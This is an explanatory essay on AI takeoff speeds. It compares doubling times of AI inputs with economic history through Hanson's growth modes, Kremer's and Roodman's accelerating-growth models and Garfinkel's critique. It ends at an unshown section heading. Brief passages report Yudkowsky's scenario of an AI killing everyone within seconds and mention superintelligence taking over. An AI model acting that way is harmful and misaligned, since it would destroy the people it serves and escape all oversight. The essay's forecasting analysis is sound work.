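# Growth-rate arguments about AI takeoff, and how AI doubling times compare with economic history

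## Doubling times and what "takeoff" means

In writing about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the transition from AI that has little effect on the world's course to AI that dominates it. Among people who think this transition is possible, some expect it to take decades, some a few years, and some days or less. The speed matters because governments, companies and safety researchers need time to notice a change before they can respond to it.

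People on every side of the debate about AI takeoff often argue from growth rates. They look at how long the world economy has taken to double in the past and how quickly measures of AI capability double now, and ask whether AI that does AI research would make each doubling shorter than the one before.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the fraction by which a quantity increases in a year. A doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if that rate holds. After *T* years of growth at rate *g*, the quantity stands at (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting size, so the doubling time is the *T* that makes this equal to 2:

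$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, and at 3% it doubles in about 23 years. Growth of 19% a year doubles it in four years, 30% in 2.6 years, and 100% in one year. (The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well at 3%, but at 100% it gives 0.7 of a year, so it fails for exactly the rates in dispute here.)

Economists usually quote percentages and AI researchers usually quote doubling times. A doubling time of *T* years converts to an annual growth rate of *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1. Since the early 2010s, the compute used to train machine-learning models (the chips, and the data centers and electricity that run them) has doubled about every six months, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). At that rate it quadruples every year, which is annual growth of 300%. World output, growing at 3% a year,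 takes about 47 years to quadruple. But compute is an input to AI, and quadrupling an input need not make the result four times as useful.

World output, or gross world product, is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The adjustment matters when technology improves very unevenly. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods that become ten times cheaper, while the other half goes on goods whose prices stay the same. The same income then buys about 1.8 times as much of the old mix of goods. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the income buys only 2.0 times as much, because the goods that did not get cheaper now account for nearly all of the cost. So measured output can rise modestly while some technology improves very quickly.

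### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A doubling time need not be constant. The quantities in the table all take 16 years to double the first time, but their later doublings take different amounts of time. The figures are in years.

| Growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for 32-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 496 |
| Exponential | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 80 |
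| Double exponential | 16 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 41 |
| Hyperbolic | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 31 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes 16 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doubling times (16 + 8 + 4 + ...) add up to 32 years. The formula therefore reaches infinity in year 32, although the quantity has only doubled by year 16.

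The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard equation that covers all but the third row. Write *A* for the quantity and let its rate of change be

$$\dot{A} = kA^{p}$$

where *k* and *p* are constants. With *p* = 0 the quantity grows by a fixed amount and the result is a straight line. With *p* = 1 growth is in proportion to size, as in a population with steady birth and death rates, and the result is exponential. Any *p* above 1 produces a hyperbola. The exponent also fixes the pattern of doublings, since each one takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the last. The hyperbolic row of the table has *p* = 2.

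Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date only as an artefact of using powers of *A* for the rate of change. If the rate of change is *A* log *A* instead, growth is still superexponential (its rate keeps rising and doubling times keep shrinking), but the quantity stays finite at every date. The table's double exponential row follows this equation from a starting value of 2, with time rescaled so that the first doubling takes 16 years. The difference from the hyperbola looks small over five doublings, but the tenth doubling takes a little over two years on the double exponential and about eleven days on the hyperbola.

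Ord doubts that anyone who works on hyperbolic models believes a real quantity will actually reach infinity. Something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, slows the growth first, just as a population that seems to grow exponentially at the start turns out to follow an S-shaped curve. Hyperbolic models are meant to fit only for a while, but a quantity can grow a great deal in a short time. In the table's example, the first five doublings take 31 years and the next five take less than one. If the curve stopped fitting after those ten doublings, the quantity would already have grown about a thousandfold.

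### The intelligence explosion

The idea that AI might produce growth of this kind goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this proviso, though Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* keeps it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within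 the twentieth century.

The argument gives a reason to expect repeated improvement but does not establish its rate. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that one manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they amount to only about 21%. If each machine instead finds a 10% gain in the same amount of time, the result is ordinary exponential growth. An explosion requires the gains to grow or the time between generations to shrink. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) called the quantity at issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved abilities to work on itself.

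Yudkowsky also insisted that an intelligence explosion and an economic speed-up are separate theses. An economy could grow far faster than today by running very many machines that match a skilled human worker, even if none were smarter than the smartest living person. An AI could also, in principle, become much smarter inside one laboratory before economic statistics showed any change. Much confusion about takeoff comes from mistaking one thesis for the other, and of the two common definitions of takeoff speed, one concerns AI intelligence and the other economic growth.

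### Takeoff by the clock and takeoff by output

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines takeoff speed by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to radically superintelligent. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

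People still measure takeoff this way, though they tend to replace "human level" with something easier to recognise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports the group's estimate that this would take 1.5 years if development runs at full speed. That would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, though the match is loose because his endpoints are different.

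In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. On his definition, a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. If output doubles within a single year without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. The four-to-one ratio is consistent with most of economic history. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts checked estimates of past output and found only two apparent cases where output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long, neither later than 3000 BC.

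"Gradual takeoff" is a better term for this than "slow takeoff". Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and the world economy has never grown that fast. At its recent rate of 3% a year, it grows by about 13% over four years, while Christiano's definition requires 100%. Gradual takeoff is also superexponential, because the doubling time falls from four years to one. Tom Davidson, who has modelled the transition in detail, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer for this, because progress can be continuous and still very fast.

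*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a toy model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces about as much as humans do, because over the next year AI output goes from 100% to 300% of the human level. Four years earlier, AI produced almost nothing. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% over those four years, and by more than 100% in the fifth. This counts as gradual takeoff because output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. Someone living through it would still see the economy go from a good year to a complete transformation in about four years.

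The categories are also closer together than their names suggest. If AI output quadruples each year in the same model, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces about half as much as humans. Total output has then risen by about two-thirds over the preceding four years, which is short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. The difference between tripling and quadrupling AI output each year is modest, and it would be hard to tell in advance which would happen.

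Yudkowsky objects that this approach misses the scenario he expects. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that his main picture has the economy growing at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds, with no measurable period of extraordinary growth beforehand. He would accept the claim that no four-year doubling comes first, but only if an AI converting the solar system over a few days counts as a doubling of "world output". This seems a fair complaint about the definition, but the definition is still useful because much of his disagreement with Christiano is about whether AI will transform the economy before it can do anything so drastic.

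The same events can count as a fast takeoff on one measure but not on the other. If limited AI spreads through the economy for a decade and doubles output in four years, and a later system then goes from human level to superintelligence in a single day, the takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition and gradual by Christiano's. If a laboratory's system instead takes nine months to make that transition while the world economy grows at 3% a year, and then doubles output within a year, the takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's.

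Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers a third measure: how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. On the classic fast view, AI improves itself for some months while hardware, batteries and materials advance at about their usual speed, and then centuries of progress arrive within months or less. On the "slow" view, the change takes years because AI has to automate the physical production of chips and machines as well as the research. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all, even when they expect human-level AI soon. Agreeing on when capable AI will arrive would therefore not settle the disagreement about what it would do to the world.

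*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that people with similar training and the same data often make very different forecasts about human-level AI, even after agreeing on definitions. On the speed of takeoff specifically, four positions stand out. The economist Robin Hanson argues that the world economy may enter a new growth mode, a long period of roughly constant growth like those of farming and industry, in which it would double in weeks or months. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, in which weaker AI transforms the economy before the systems that eventually dominate arrive. Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to improve itself could go from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority within days or hours. A more sceptical group, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects bottlenecks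 in physical production, regulation and the habits of organisations to keep economic change slow even if AI becomes very capable.

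## Hanson's argument that the next economy could double in weeks

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, based his forecast of very fast growth on economic history and only afterwards asked what might cause it. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years, dividing that history into a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another similar jump comes, the world economy will then double in weeks.

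### Fitting two million years of output

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson started from a series that the economic historian Brad DeLong had built from population estimates. People lived close to subsistence through most of history, so total output roughly followed population. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures, which came from a single forty-year-old source, with newer estimates of about ten thousand people in 2,000,000 BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points, and only those two are older than 10,000 BC.

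He first described the series as a sum of exponentials. Hunting grows slowly and makes up nearly all of the total until farming, which starts out tiny but grows faster, catches up. From then on, the total grows at farming's rate. Four such terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best single hyperbola, the rival model that treats history as one smooth acceleration. But one of the four terms, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, matched no obvious stage of history. Hanson thought this term appeared only because the change from farming to industry had been slower than a simple sum allows.

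So he tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

$$C(x,y) = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form. With *a* = 1 it is a plain sum. When *a* is large, the total stays close to whichever mode is bigger, so the switch between modes is abrupt. A small *a* makes the two modes blend for a long time. With this extra freedom, three modes fitted with an average error of 1.7%, slightly better than four had before, using the same number of adjustable parameters.

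| Mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Doubling time, CES | Speed-up over previous mode, CES | Growth in output due to the mode, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 250-fold | about 190-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 140-fold | over 590-fold so far |

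Hanson calculates the speed-up for hunting relative to the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years according to the fossil record. He added brain size as a benchmark for growth before humans.

### Why industry arrived more smoothly than farming

In the CES form, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*). For the farming transition, the fitted *a* is 2.4, and farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years. For industry, *a* is 0.094, and the same rise takes about 430 years, compared with about 40 years under a plain sum.

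The transition to industry took fewer years than the transition to farming, but it was smoother relative to the pace of the economy it replaced. It lasted 430 years, nearly half of a farming-era doubling, while the transition to farming lasted 2,400 years, about 1% of a hunting-era doubling. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming.

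This is also why the two fits give different doubling times for industry. In the CES fit, the industrial transition reaches its midpoint only in 2020, so the 15-year doubling time of the late twentieth century is still falling towards 6.3 years. The fitted values imply growth of close to 6% a year by the mid-2020s, but world output has grown at about 3%. Official statistics may miss some of the value of new and better goods, but they would have to miss about half of all growth for the forecast to be right. The 6.3-year figure therefore looks doubtful, and Hanson's shortest forecasts depend on it.

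### From the fit to a forecast

Hanson treats each speed-up as a random draw from a fixed distribution, so past speed-ups suggest how large the next might be. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the CES fit gives doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

Hanson's other fit, a sum of exponentials, gives a far less precise forecast. It splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, of about fifteenfold and fourfold, and the same procedure then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A four-year doubling falls short of the 30% annual growth that usually counts as explosive. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the 58-year term was a real growth mode or just an artifact of fitting exponentials to a gradual change. The 54 rough data points can't really settle this, since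 the two fits are almost equally good. Hanson preferred the CES version.

The projection also depends on the doubling time it starts from. If growth sped up by a round factor of 100, a doubling time of 6.3 years would fall to about three weeks, one of 15 years to about eight weeks, and today's 23 years to twelve weeks. Doubling every twelve weeks would make the economy 20 times larger in a year, while doubling every three weeks would make it more than 150,000 times larger.

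Hanson's estimate has changed for these reasons. He announced the first version in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), with a range from one month to four years. Econlib (2004) quoted a passage in which he gave seven to sixteen days. In the later blog post *The Great Cycle Rule*, he settled on "about a month". He doesn't show his calculation there, but most of the difference probably comes from starting with an industrial doubling time of fifteen years instead of six. Fifteen years is 180 months, so a speed-up of 180 gives exactly one month.

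His estimates of when the next mode would arrive are much less precise. Hunting and farming each lasted about eight or nine doublings of output, and at that rate the successor to industry should have appeared by 1996. The era of brain growth lasted about 16 doublings, which would put the date at 2072. Other ways of counting give dates as late as 2162.

Hanson also refitted both models using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials then predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2060, although its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time barely changed (6.4 years). This is decent evidence that the curves describe the industrial transition well. But that transition was well under way by 1900, so the refit doesn't show whether a further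 mode will come or how much faster it would be.

If one does come, the change could be abrupt. *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, considers a transition as gradual, in relative terms, as the industrial one. Within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, the economy would begin to double annually, and within two more it might grow a millionfold. With the CES values and a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, output rises by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though Hanson does not expect any one machine or company to get far ahead of the rest.

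### Machine minds that can be copied

In the 2008 article, Hanson uses elimination to look for what would cause the next jump, since the historical pattern doesn't show it. Improving one part of a complex system brings diminishing gains to the whole, so a breakthrough in a single small sector could not speed up everything. Even radical nanotechnology, he argued, would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was then less than 10% of US output. But about two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap replacement for human workers would affect nearly the whole economy.

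Hanson thought the most likely replacement was whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then run a computer model that responds as the original would. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost thousands or less. Hanson later described a society of these copies in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). His economic argument requires only machines that do most important mental work as well as people and are cheap to copy, so it would apply equally to AI systems that developers train from data.

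Hanson offers an explanation for why machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing explosive growth. He pictures tasks as a landscape, with the ones people do best on high ground, and machine ability as a rising sea. So far the sea has covered a little land at a time, and machines have mostly made the remaining human tasks more valuable. But when machines come close to general human ability, the sea would reach the edge of a wide plateau, and a small further rise would let machines take over a huge number of jobs at once.

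Growth would then speed up for several reasons, none of which requires machines to become smarter than people. A factory can produce a machine worker in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person, which Hanson thought could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once computers do most of the work, the cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on developing computers, making their cost fall even faster.

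The mechanism makes a large acceleration plausible, but the specific figures of two weeks or a month come from the historical pattern. Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, modelled the idea using deliberately conservative assumptions and found that growth rises dramatically once machines start replacing labour. When he cited his modelling in the paper on growth modes, he gave a doubling time of "a year or so, or even much less".

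### Why the whole economy would speed up together

Hanson expects the acceleration to be broad because he thinks most innovation consists of small improvements made by the people who build and use things. A system with many parts improves more smoothly than any one part, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made. He therefore thought it unlikely that a single machine would improve itself unnoticed for a week and then take over the world. He debated this question with Yudkowsky later in 2008.

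Such smooth improvement is a little hard to reconcile with Hanson's own data, in which the growth rate has jumped a hundredfold. He argues that a new mode of growth begins as a small, fast-growing activity inside the old economy and changes the overall growth rate only once it has become large. He gives scientific journals as a possible example. Their number doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. An activity that doubled every month would give much less warning, since it could grow from a millionth of the economy's size to the size of the whole economy in about 20 months.

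In a piece for The Blaze, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150, because AI's share of the economy was very low and rising very slowly. He was nonetheless "pretty sure" that once such AI was as cheap to rent as human workers, the economy could double every few months or faster. On the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu agreed that extrapolating from AI's share of the economy gives a wait of centuries, but they rejected the method and preferred to ask how many core capabilities AI still lacks. Hanson's own account of growth modes gives another reason to doubt the method, because it holds that a new mode's share stays tiny until shortly before that mode takes over.

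### Few transitions and no known cause

Human history contains only two of these transitions. The third speed-up in Hanson's sample compares the growth of animal brains with that of human populations, and he concedes that brain size is not obviously a form of output. The hunting era's doubling time is also partly a guess. If the human population began its steady growth 200,000 years ago instead of two million, that doubling time would be about ten times shorter, and the speed-up from hunting to farming would be about 25-fold instead of 250-fold. A 25-fold speed-up would shorten a 15-year doubling time to about seven months.

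The absence of a cause for the pattern seems to me a bigger problem than the shortage of data.

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That could explain why modes arrive in sequence, but not why each should be 150 or 250 times faster than the last. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky similarly sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

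*The Great Cycle Rule* extends this kind of reasoning to other quantities. Hanson notes that the typical size of human groups went from thirty among foragers to a thousand among farmers and a million under industry, each roughly the square of the one before. If that pattern continued, the next era would have groups of a trillion. He also finds that each era's best-known cycle (ice ages, the rise and fall of empires, business cycles) lasts a quarter to a third of its doubling time, and says he has no idea why. With only three eras and many quantities to choose from, some will fit a pattern by chance, and the speed-ups in growth could be among them.

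Others have extrapolated from the same three eras to much slower growth. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* puts annual growth at under 0.01% for the stone age, below 1% for farming and in single digits for industry. Continuing that sequence gives double-digit growth and a doubling time of years. Much of the difference from Hanson's estimate comes from rounding. His fit puts annual growth at about 0.0003% for hunting and 0.08% for farming, a far bigger jump than "under 0.01%" to "below 1%" suggests.

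Hanson has been fairly open about how weak the evidence is. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days. When the 2008 article opened with the statement that he expected a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he complained on his blog that this was too bold, and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" follow. He argues that the forecast should still be taken seriously because there are very few other guides to a change of this size, and because a forecast of farming or industrial growth rates would have seemed just as fantastic before those transitions. This is a good reply to the objection that weekly or monthly doublings are absurd, but it supports a doubling time of a year equally well.

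## World output as one accelerating curve

Other researchers see one long acceleration where Hanson sees separate growth modes. They think growth has sped up as the world economy has become larger, and that the farming and industrial revolutions were fast stretches of a single curve. Christiano gave a simple version of this view in a blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, by listing how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. He rounded the lengths and used data from DeLong, whose series Hanson also used.

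| Doubling ended in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Doubling times fell from 1,000 years to 15 in seven steps, so each doubling took on average about 55% as long as the one before. If that ratio had held after 1975, all later doublings together would have taken 18 years, and output would have reached infinity in about 1993. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years, and Christiano put the one after that at more than 20. In *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander shows a graph of doubling times falling along a nearly straight line that would reach zero early in the twenty-first century. He dates the end of the pattern to 1960.

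Christiano still thought "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". He sketched a future in which successive doublings of output take 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, though he had little idea whether this would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. This scenario is a gradual takeoff by his definition, because output rises about 2.6-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

### More people, more ideas, more output

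In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a cause for the acceleration. Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Kremer adapted a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology drive each other. A larger population has more people who might discover something, and everyone can use a discovery at the same time. Better technology raises output. For most of history, extra output fed more people instead of making each person richer, and the larger population then made more discoveries.

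A simplified version of the model shows why this loop produces hyperbolic growth. Suppose output depends on technology *A*, population *P* and a fixed amount of land:

$$Y = A P^{1-w}$$

Here *w* measures how much the shortage of land holds output back. If *w* is one third, doubling the population without improving technology raises output by only 59%, and everyone becomes poorer. Now suppose population always adjusts until output per person is back at subsistence. *A* must then be proportional to *P*^*w*, which means that population grows 1/*w* times as fast as technology. If technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people looking for ideas, so that it equals *cP*, then

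$$\frac{\dot P}{P} = \frac{1}{w}\,\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{c}{w}\,P$$

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. Output does the same, because output per person stays constant.

More generally, output might follow

$$\dot Y = sY^{1+b}$$

where *b* is 1 in the simplest version of the model and 0 for ordinary exponential growth. (This is the earlier equation for hyperbolic growth with *p* = 1 + *b*.) The time that output takes to double from *Y* is

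$$T(Y) = \int_{Y}^{2Y}\frac{dx}{s\,x^{1+b}} = \frac{1-2^{-b}}{sb}\;Y^{-b}$$

Starting from 2*Y* instead of *Y* multiplies this time by 2^(−*b*). Using population figures going back a million years, Kremer obtained estimates of *b* between 1.0 and 1.2. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a similar pattern in DeLong's output series, where growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy.

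The acceleration weakens if ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If each researcher's contribution to technology's growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−β), the same steps give *b* = 1 − β*w*. Roodman cites an estimate of 3.1 for β, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues derived from American data since 1930. With that estimate, if *w* is one third, *b* is slightly negative and Kremer's mechanism produces no acceleration. If *w* is one tenth, the value in one of Roodman's illustrations, *b* is about 0.7. But modern research may be a poor guide to how quickly ideas got harder for ancient farmers to find.

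### Roodman's forecast of 2047

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to fit the accelerating curve in a way that allowed for accidents of history. A plague or an early invention changes growth for centuries afterwards, so it isn't enough to treat it as an error in one data point. Roodman's equation adds random shocks that feed into later growth:

$$dY = \left(sY^{1+b} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y\cdot Y^{1+b}}\;dW$$

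The first term is growth from reinvesting output. The second, where δ is negative, is the gradual loss of what people have built or learned. In the last term, *dW* is a small random step and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form of shock partly because it lets him solve the equation exactly, so it may be a poor measure of how random history was.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a growth equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when it was $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The best fit has *b* = 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Half of the paths simulated from 2019 reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability that a path never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, but this assumes the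 equation is correct, so it is very weak evidence about how likely an explosion is in the real world.

Actual world output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulated paths that start in 10,000 BC. This is a weak test because Roodman fitted the model to the same data. In a better test, he predicted each data point using only earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulated paths. The model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and overestimated it in recent decades.

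Roodman's simple curve, which explodes in 2047, greatly overestimates recent growth. It is already rising by more than 6% a year in 2019, but actual output grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, doubling over that period. By 2026 the curve reaches about $133 trillion, whereas growth of 3% a year since 2019 would give about $90 trillion. The median explosion date was 2031 when Roodman used only data up to 2000, and adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047.

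The model does even worse on output per person, which changed little for millennia and then rose steeply. When the model is fitted to that series, its median path explodes by 6600 BC.

Roodman posted a new version of the technical paper in May 2026. Its abstract contrasts the model with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, while the abstract of his 2020 draft gave more attention to explosion turning into collapse. The median date is still 2047. The data still end in 2019, so the paper doesn't test the forecast against the years since.

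Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output shoots up before falling to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth theory suggests. In that theory, growth settles at a constant rate because economists assume that some input, such as technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, as seems reasonable over thousands of years, growth generally speeds up or dies away. This is a good argument against treating steady growth as the default, though it doesn't show when the next acceleration will come.

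### How much is known about ancient output

All of these fits depend on figures for periods when nobody measured output. Roodman uses error ranges of 100% either way for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. He got a median explosion date of 2050 when he lowered every figure in line with its uncertainty, and 2043 when he raised them all. Because both tests move every old figure in the same direction, they don't show what happens if one important figure is too high and its neighbour too low.

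Roodman also fills many of the gaps in the data with assumptions. For years before 1500 without an income estimate, he assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death killed much of the population.

He also found an apparent mistake in one of the two early population figures that Hanson preferred. The source multiplies a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre by an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres, but gives the answer as half a million people instead of 9.7 million.

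Even estimates of modern output depend on what economists count. DeLong's preferred series includes an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to reflect new and better kinds of goods. Christiano omitted this adjustment because he thought the remaining figures were easier to compare with earlier centuries. Roodman left it out too, noting that goods had also improved between 800 and 1800.

### One curve or a single industrial break

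Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the evidence for a long acceleration is much weaker than these fits suggest. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined several archaeological datasets, and hyperbolic growth fitted the most reliable ones slightly worse than the alternatives did. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition from farming to industry would explain the evidence at least as well. Garfinkel also suspects that Kremer's model overstates innovation's contribution to growth before modern times, when people could raise output by clearing more land or spreading existing crops.

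In his reply, Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data. The main evidence for acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions is that population seems to have grown faster after AD 1 than before. If it grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, then growth at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, far more than anyone thinks happened. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is much more plausible. An error of that size would remove most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

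He still preferred the continuous curve because three separate exponentials fit the data after 1500 badly, even though their extra adjustable parameters should make them fit better. Garfinkel answered that a transition to industry could last several centuries and need not look like one exponential overtaking another. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, also gave population a one-off boost at the start of that period.

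Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether *b* equals 1, when any value above zero makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. The correction is fair, but the pre-industrial evidence is still weak. Garfinkel's estimate from population data up to 1700 put *b* between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes steady exponential growth (*b* = 0) and comes close to Roodman's 0.55, so it is hard to distinguish the two with these data.

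Roodman also pointed out that nobody has a simple theory of why growth should speed up in separate episodes, but he finds such episodes quite plausible and thinks there is a significant chance that they are all in the past. Whether growth follows a continuous curve matters for forecasting, because such a curve makes further acceleration likely within a few doublings of output, while a single past transition gives little reason to expect another.

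### Why growth stopped accelerating

The curve has failed most clearly since about 1960, the period with the best data. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that annual growth had fallen from about 6% in 1965 to about 3.5%, even though the economy had doubled three times. In earlier history, three doublings had nearly always brought faster growth. The commenter suggested that growth rates may already have peaked.

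Falling birth rates offer an explanation. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted an accelerating curve to population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. One common account is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

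This breaks one link in Kremer's loop. More people still find more ideas, and more ideas still raise output, but extra output now mostly makes people richer rather than increasing their number. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that labour, capital and technology could all build up as output grew over the past 10,000 years, and that the fall in birth rates explains why growth later became steady. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that if ideas get harder to find, even constant exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. The same models therefore predict that growth accelerates only while extra output raises population.

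The explanation is persuasive for the world as a whole, but it fits the American record less well. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If population growth were the main source of new ideas, growth in output per person should probably have slowed too. More research per person, or ideas from other countries, may have made up the difference. Roodman leaves open whether the recent steady growth is a pause or the start of a lasting slowdown.

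### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

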